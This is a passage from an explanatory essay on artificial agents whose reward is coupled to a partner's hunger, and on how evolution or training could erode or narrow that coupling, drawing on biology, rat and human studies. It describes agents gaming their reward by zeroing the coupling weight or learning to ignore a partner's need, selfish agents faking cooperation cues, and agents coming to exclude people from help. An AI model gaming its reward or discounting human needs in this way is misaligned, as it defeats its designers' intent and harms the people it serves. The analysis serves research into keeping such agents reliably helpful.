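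Sanyal's coupled agent doesn't have this protection, since it would keep more energy without the coupling. One way to add it would be to have a single mechanism read both the agent's own hunger and its partner's. But a mutation or further training could leave that mechanism intact and reduce only the weight the agent gives to its partner's hunger. The protection lasts only while no small change can weaken the agent's response to its partner's hunger without also weakening its response to its own, and gradient-based training is good at finding small changes that raise the score.

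Designers could also keep training from changing the weight. This matters if the agent's reward is the fall in its total drive. Suppose its own drive is 1, its partner's is 4 and w is 0.5, for a total of 3. If the agent could set w to zero, the total would fall to 1, earning the agent the same reward as feeding its partner until the partner's drive was zero. It might therefore learn to ignore its partner's hunger instead of relieving it.

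Even with w fixed, training could eliminate helping if it can change how the agent estimates its partner's hunger. The agent could learn an estimate that is always close to zero, so multiplying it by w would have little effect. A similar error eliminated helping in Sanyal's false-value test, even though the coupling channel stayed connected. A designer could fix the estimator too, but then the agent could not learn to estimate an unfamiliar partner's hunger.

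A fixed w also does not protect against a developer who replaces the agent with an uncoupled version, or an agent that makes altered copies of itself. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The abstract of their paper, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures to discourage deception. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful, but say regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when a system is evolvable enough for such controls.

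A developer who controlled the copying of coupled agents could restore the original weight w in every new copy. The weight would then not be heritable, so selection could not lower it, however much helping reduced the helper's fitness. Selection could still act on anything else the copies inherited, including how accurately they perceived a partner's hunger.

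## Why coupling narrows to those who are coupled

Copies that all keep w at 0.5 may still differ in whom they help, because they may register the hunger of different partners. Selection or further training can shrink the set of partners an agent registers without changing w. The result is parochial coupling, which is strong toward agents that show some cue and weak or absent toward the rest. It can arise because agents that feed selfish partners leave fewer offspring, or because an agent detects some partners' hunger better than others'.

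### How a cue protects helpers

Under random matching, indiscriminate help fails because selfish agents receive as much of it as coupled ones. But if a detectable cue distinguishes coupled agents from selfish ones, a coupled agent that responds to it gives most of its help to other coupled agents. Coupled agents then receive more help than selfish agents do, and coupling spreads if the extra help adds more fitness than helping takes away. Selection also favours coupled agents that follow the cue over those that ignore it, because feeding a selfish partner lowers the helper's fitness and brings no help in return.

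In an invented example, partners meet at random, and helping adds b = 3 to the partner's fitness and takes c = 1 from the helper's. Recognition is imperfect, so coupled agents help 90 percent of their coupled partners and 20 percent of their selfish ones. If half the population is coupled, a coupled agent gains 1.35 per round on average and loses 0.55, for a net gain of 0.8. A selfish agent gains 0.3 and loses nothing, so coupled agents lead by 0.5 per round. If coupled agents helped every partner, they would trail selfish agents by 1 per round, whatever their share of the population.

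If only 10 percent of the population is coupled, a coupled agent receives 0.27 and loses 0.27 by helping, while a selfish agent gains 0.06. Coupled agents trail by 0.06 because they rarely meet one another and mistakenly give two thirds of their help to selfish partners. When a share p of the population is coupled, their lead over selfish agents is 1.4p − 0.2, which is positive once p exceeds 1/7, or about 14 percent.

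Relatedness between partners is zero in this example, but helpers have positive relatedness to the agents they help. When half the population is coupled, coupled agents receive 82 percent of the help. Relative to their 50 percent share of the population, this gives r = (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.64. At the 14 percent threshold, the same calculation gives an r of exactly 1/3, which equals c/b. Using a cue to direct help therefore creates the assortment that Hamilton's rule requires.

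If coupled agents mistakenly help 40 percent of selfish partners instead of 20 percent, they need to make up 40 percent of the population before they gain. If they mistakenly help 60 percent of selfish partners, they never gain, even though they still favour one another.

A cue also makes it easier for coupling to get started. Rare helpers that help everyone need an assortment of more than 1/3 to spread. Rare helpers that use the cue need only 0.1, at the original error rates.

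### Arbitrary tags on a grid

The cue need not reveal anything about coupling if relatives live close together. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, simulated agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, each interacting with up to four neighbours. Each agent inherits one of four visible tags and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours with the same tag and one for whether to help neighbours with a different tag. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03, so b/c is 3 here too. Offspring settle in an empty square beside their parent.

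After 2,000 rounds, about 75 percent of agents helped only neighbours with their own tag, 15 percent helped everyone, 8 percent helped no one and 2 percent helped only neighbours with a different tag. The tag works as a cue because offspring inherit both the tag and the rules for helping, so a neighbour with the same tag is often a relative. A selfish agent can carry a popular tag, but its offspring also settle around it, and they don't help it.

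In the full model, agents that helped everyone seem to have been scarce because of competition from agents that helped only their own tag, rather than exploitation by selfish agents. When the modellers later left only broad helpers and selfish agents on the grid, the broad helpers outnumbered the selfish ones by about ten to one. Agents that helped only their own tag accepted help from broad helpers at the borders between clusters and gave none back. This advantage became decisive after about 300 rounds, when the grid had filled up and clusters with different tags met more often. Before that, broad helpers had been the most common type for a while in 16 of 50 runs.

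It is a little surprising that broad helping did so well, since Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule would require b/c to exceed 4 on a square grid. But their networks have no empty places, while over a third of Hammond and Axelrod's grid typically stayed empty. An extra offspring on that grid does not have to displace a neighbour, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Counterfeit cues

If partners meet at random, a tag that anyone can carry does not protect helpers from exploitation. Hamilton imagined a gene, or a set of genes inherited together, that gives its bearer a visible feature, the ability to recognise it in others and a tendency to help those that have it. Richard Dawkins later called such a feature a green beard. As Koliofotis (2021) explains in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, biologists doubt that such helping can last, because a mutant, called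 a falsebeard, can keep the beard without helping.

Using the earlier numbers, with half the population coupled, a rare selfish agent that shows the cue receives 1.35 per round and gives no help, compared with 0.8 for a coupled agent and 0.3 for a selfish agent without the cue. These cue-bearing selfish agents therefore spread. Once every selfish agent shows the cue, coupled agents help 90 percent of all partners and trail by 0.9 per round, which is almost as bad as helping everyone.

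Koliofotis defends a version that would be harder to fake, based on the work of the economist Robert Frank (not the biologist Frank cited earlier). Suppose that one emotion, such as sympathy, produces both the help and a visible expression. A mutation that weakens sympathy then also changes the expression, so a defector looks different from a cooperator. Koliofotis calls this a red beard. The argument assumes that mutations can affect the help or the expression only through the emotion. If separate mechanisms produced them, selection could remove the help and leave the expression. Koliofotis answers that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the two would probably share parts. This is plausible for animals, though Koliofotis acknowledges that the genetics of human emotions remain largely unknown.

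Artificial agents are in a weaker position. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, an agent's expression reflects only its own energy. A hungry selfish agent would look the same as a hungry coupled one, so the expression is a cue of need but not of coupling. A designer could change this by making the expression reflect the agent's total drive, including w·D_partner, though neither Koliofotis nor Yoshida and Man propose this. A coupled agent would then look distressed when its partner went hungry, and a selfish one would not. But a program can use separate weights for choosing actions and for the expression, so a single mutation could set the first to zero and leave the second at 0.5, producing a selfish agent that still looks coupled.

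### Help as evidence of a stake

A cue can also stay reliable if giving it requires a sacrifice that fakers would not make. Help itself can be such a cue. In *Cooperating to show that you care*, Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) begin with the example of Martu women in Australia's Western Desert, who hunt small animals and share the meat. Better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch and often take home little of it. The women say they gain friendship and trust, including confidence that someone will look after their children while they hunt.

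Barclay and colleagues model this as two games in a row. In the first, one agent can help another, losing c to give b. In the second, the recipient decides whether to trust the helper, and if it does, the helper can repay or betray that trust. The helper may have a stake s in the recipient, but the recipient does not know how large it is.

In an invented trust game, the helper and the recipient each get 0 if there is no trust and 1 if the helper repays it. If the helper betrays the recipient, the helper gets 1.5 and the recipient loses 1. A helper with stake s in the recipient repays trust if 1 + s is greater than 1.5 − s, so s must exceed 0.25. In the first game, the helper loses 2 by helping and the recipient gains 2. An indifferent agent does not help, because it would lose 2 to gain 1.5 by betrayal. An agent with a stake of 0.5 does help, because it gains 1 from repaid trust and 1.5 through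 the recipient's total of 3, which together exceed the 2 it loses. Without the trust game it would not help, because its stake in the recipient's gain of 2 is worth only 1.

The condition for unconditional help in this model is sb > c, which Barclay and colleagues note resembles Hamilton's rule. They also find that help can work as a signal even when it does the recipient no good, because only the helper's loss deters an indifferent agent from helping.

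For coupled agents, a lot depends on whether the stake is real. An agent with w = 0.5 but no real stake would make the same choices and end up with a fitness of 1 − 2 = −1. To deter indifferent agents, the help must cost more than the 1.5 they could gain by betrayal, but repaid trust returns only 1. Costly help can therefore reveal a coupling weight without protecting it from selection. A longer relationship might bring back more than the help cost, although selfish agents that plan ahead would then have a reason to repay trust too. (These are inferences from the model, which treats an agent's concern for others as a rough measure of its real stake.)

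Strong coupling can also make a recipient careless. With these payoffs, a recipient that gives the helper a weight w above 2/3 trusts it without asking for any signal. If the helper betrays it, the recipient loses 1 in fitness but is still satisfied, because it counts more than two thirds of the helper's gain of 1.5 as its own. An agent with w = 1 toward everyone would be easy to exploit, which is a further reason for selection to favour agents that check for a signal first.

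### Reading a partner by one's own expressions

Coupling could narrow even without reproduction or selfish agents. In Yoshida and Man's self-decoder experiment, for example, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression.

An agent's expression is a list of five numbers, which a small fixed network calculates from the agent's energy. The network's weights are random but the same for both agents. The possessor uses its own expression and energy to train a second network, the decoder, to recover energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression and uses the result in place of the partner's true energy.

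Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with decoders left at their random starting values. They also compared letting the possessor observe its partner's raw expression with letting it observe the decoded energy. The table gives the average number of steps that pairs survived in the grid, with 95 percent confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
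| Observation only, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation only, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Both, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The trained decoder made a large difference when the possessor had both coupling and observation. Surprisingly, coupled pairs with an untrained decoder still lasted three to five times as long as uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the simpler food-sharing task, and they suggest it happened here because energy in the grid varies continuously. A random decoder's output may still change steadily as the partner gets hungrier, so feeding the partner can lower the estimated drive even though the estimate is wrong. In other runs the output may have changed in the wrong direction. The very wide intervals are consistent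 with a mixture of successes and failures, though Yoshida and Man call for more experiments.

The method works because both agents express hunger in the same way. The paper justifies this by pointing to animals of one species, which presumably have similar mechanisms for expressing emotion. The experiments did not include a partner with a different expression network.

Coupling could discourage helping if an agent misreads its partner's signal, as an invented example suggests. Suppose an agent glows more brightly as its deficit grows, so that a deficit of 0.8 gives a brightness of 0.8, while its partner dims as its own deficit grows. At a deficit of 0.8 the partner glows at 0.2, which the agent reads as near contentment. If the agent gives it a meal, the partner's deficit falls to 0.7 and its brightness rises to 0.3. The agent's estimate of the partner's drive then rises from 0.04 to 0.09,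 so the coupled agent loses reward by helping. Training would teach it not to feed this partner, however large its coupling weight.

Most partners that differ from the agent would probably not be its exact opposites, and the results for untrained decoders suggest that they might still receive some help. But the help would be less reliable, and the agent's training would not correct the decoder's errors, because the decoder learns only from the agent's own states.

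This kind of narrowing favours agents of similar design, whether or not they are coupled. An agent would perfectly read a selfish copy with the same expression network, but might misread a coupled agent from another developer. The two kinds of narrowing coincide only if coupled agents are also similar in design.

### Familiarity in rats and people

Rats provide some evidence that experience, rather than kinship, can determine whom an animal helps. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube whose door opened only from the outside. They repeated this for 12 days and counted how many free rats learned to open the door. All the free rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a white strain, and some of the trapped rats were Long-Evans, a black-and-white strain.

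| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Learned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Cagemate, own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger, own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger, other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with one rat of the other strain | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had earlier lived with one rat of the other strain | Stranger, other strain | 8 of 12 |
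| Raised from birth by the other strain | Stranger, other strain | 5 of 8 |
| Raised from birth by the other strain | Stranger, own strain | 1 of 8 |

After spending two weeks with a single Long-Evans rat, Sprague-Dawley rats also helped Long-Evans strangers. Sprague-Dawley rats raised by Long-Evans rats mostly ignored their own strain, so shared genes did not produce helping without experience. The only one of these rats to open the door was also the only one that had been with other Sprague-Dawley pups after its eyes opened.

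Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that in the wild, a rat that helps the type of rat it grew up with will mostly help relatives. In unusual conditions, such as a laboratory, it can still be misled into helping non-relatives, much as a bird can be misled into feeding a cuckoo. Nobody measured a coupling weight in these rats, and they may have opened the door for reasons other than the trapped rat's distress.

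The groups were small and all male, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, which may have affected their behaviour. Other experiments had partly similar results. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, 6 of 8 rats learned to free a cagemate of their own strain, and none of 8 learned to free a stranger of the other strain. The cagemates and strangers differed in both strain and familiarity, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* reports that four of seven studies found differences by strain or familiarity. It also cites work in which adolescent rats, unlike adults, showed no bias toward their own group, so the bias may develop with age.

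People show a similar pattern in groups not based on kinship. Hein and colleagues (2010) had football fans watch a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could reduce the other man's pain by accepting some themselves. Activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that also responds to one's own pain, best predicted whether a fan would help a supporter of his own team. This result is perhaps the closest human parallel to a coupled drive, although the correlation does not show that shared distress caused the help.

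Language models can also favour their own kind in a limited sense. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between products, academic papers and films described either by people or by language models. The models tended to choose those described by a language model. This suggests that traces of shared origin can influence an AI system's choices without any developer intending it. If coupled agents were built on such models, they could come to use those traces to decide whom to help. The study has little direct bearing on coupling, however, because the models had no drive to regulate, gave up nothing and were not responding to anyone's need.

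### Withholding help and doing harm

The selection argument for narrowing implies that agents will give outsiders zero weight rather than the negative weight a spiteful agent would give them. Likewise, in Hammond and Axelrod's model, agents that favour their own tag don't help agents with other tags, but they never give up fitness to injure them.

Competition between groups can explain why individuals harm outsiders rather than just not helping them. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 members of one generation. Individuals could be altruistic or not, and hostile to other groups ("parochial") or tolerant. Altruists gave up some of their own resources to produce something that the whole group shared. Tolerant individuals benefited from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups. Only individuals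 that were both altruistic and parochial fought in wars, where 14 percent of the fighters died. The winners' offspring replaced the dead on the losing side.

Within any one group, selection worked against both altruism and hostility. The two traits could last only together. Hostility led to wars, and groups with more fighters tended to win them. Evenly matched groups avoided war, so fighters mostly defeated groups with fewer fighters, and the land they won went largely to the offspring of other fighters. This produced the assortment that altruism required, even though group size was fixed and, as in Taylor's patch model, a group could not grow by being helpful.

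The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of individuals were parochial altruists and three quarters of contacts between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state the figures were 4 percent and 24 percent. The population could switch between the two in fewer than 200 generations. Larger groups and more migration made both war and parochial altruism less common, because they reduced the differences between groups.

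Choi and Bowles claim only that these traits could have evolved together if genes for them exist, not that such genes exist. They add that teaching and experience can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders.

For artificial agents, whether one group gains from another's failure matters more than whether the groups fight. A developer creates such a gain by scoring groups of agents and replacing the worst group with copies from the best. Group scoring can protect coupling inside the group, so the same procedure could preserve a positive weight toward insiders and favour a negative one toward everyone else. If groups do not compete for places, hostility brings no such gain and only forgoes the benefits of peaceful contact.

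In animals the two often appear together, so they are easy to confuse. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats that did not learn to open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out. Among Hein's football fans, the best predictor of refusing to help a rival was activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, while the fan watched the rival in pain. That looks more like a negative weight than a zero one, but the fans had no option to do further harm.

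### Whether narrowing is inevitable

The selection argument depends on selfish partners, a cue that separates them from coupled ones, and inherited differences in how agents respond to it. If any of these is missing, coupling can stay broad. Selfish partners may also be too rare to matter. Suppose agents that use the cue never miss a coupled partner but still feed 20 percent of selfish ones. Compared with helping everyone, they save 0.8 per round for each selfish partner they meet. If 5 percent of partners are selfish, the average saving is 0.04. If recognition uses 0.05 in energy or computing time, agents that help everyone would do better.

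This protection is unstable, because broad helping lets selfish agents multiply. Once they exceed about 6 percent, recognition pays for itself again. A population might hover near that point or swing around it, with some agents checking their partners and others not bothering. (This is a guess from the arithmetic, and a simulation could easily show something else.)

Broad coupling can also last where the helper has a large enough real stake in everyone around it, because a cue of coupling is then of no use to it. In the grid simulations, broad helping can survive against selfish agents when neighbours are mostly relatives, but not against agents that help only those who share their tag. Narrowing therefore seems likely when many types compete openly, but much less likely when a developer controls copying and leaves no competing types in the population.

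Most of these boundaries would exclude people. A person may care about an artificial agent, but has no coupling weight that the agent could detect and does not display an agent's hunger signals. Selection would therefore favor helping people only as long as they gave something back or controlled how agents were copied. An agent that learned to recognize need from its own expressions would also have trouble recognizing it in people, since its expression of a low battery looks nothing like a human face in pain.

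A designer could stop selection from removing help for people by giving them their own coupling weight, fixed in every copy and independent of any cue. To stop the decoder from misreading people, the designer would have to train it on their expressions together with reliable information about what they need, which is much harder to obtain than an agent's own energy level.

Standard tests of helping would probably miss both failures, because the partner usually has the same design as the helper. A better test would vary the partner's expression network, visible tag and coupling weight one at a time while keeping its need constant. If help drops when only the tag changes, the agent is treating the tag as a sign of group membership. If help drops when only the expression network changes, the agent may be unable to tell that the partner is hungry.
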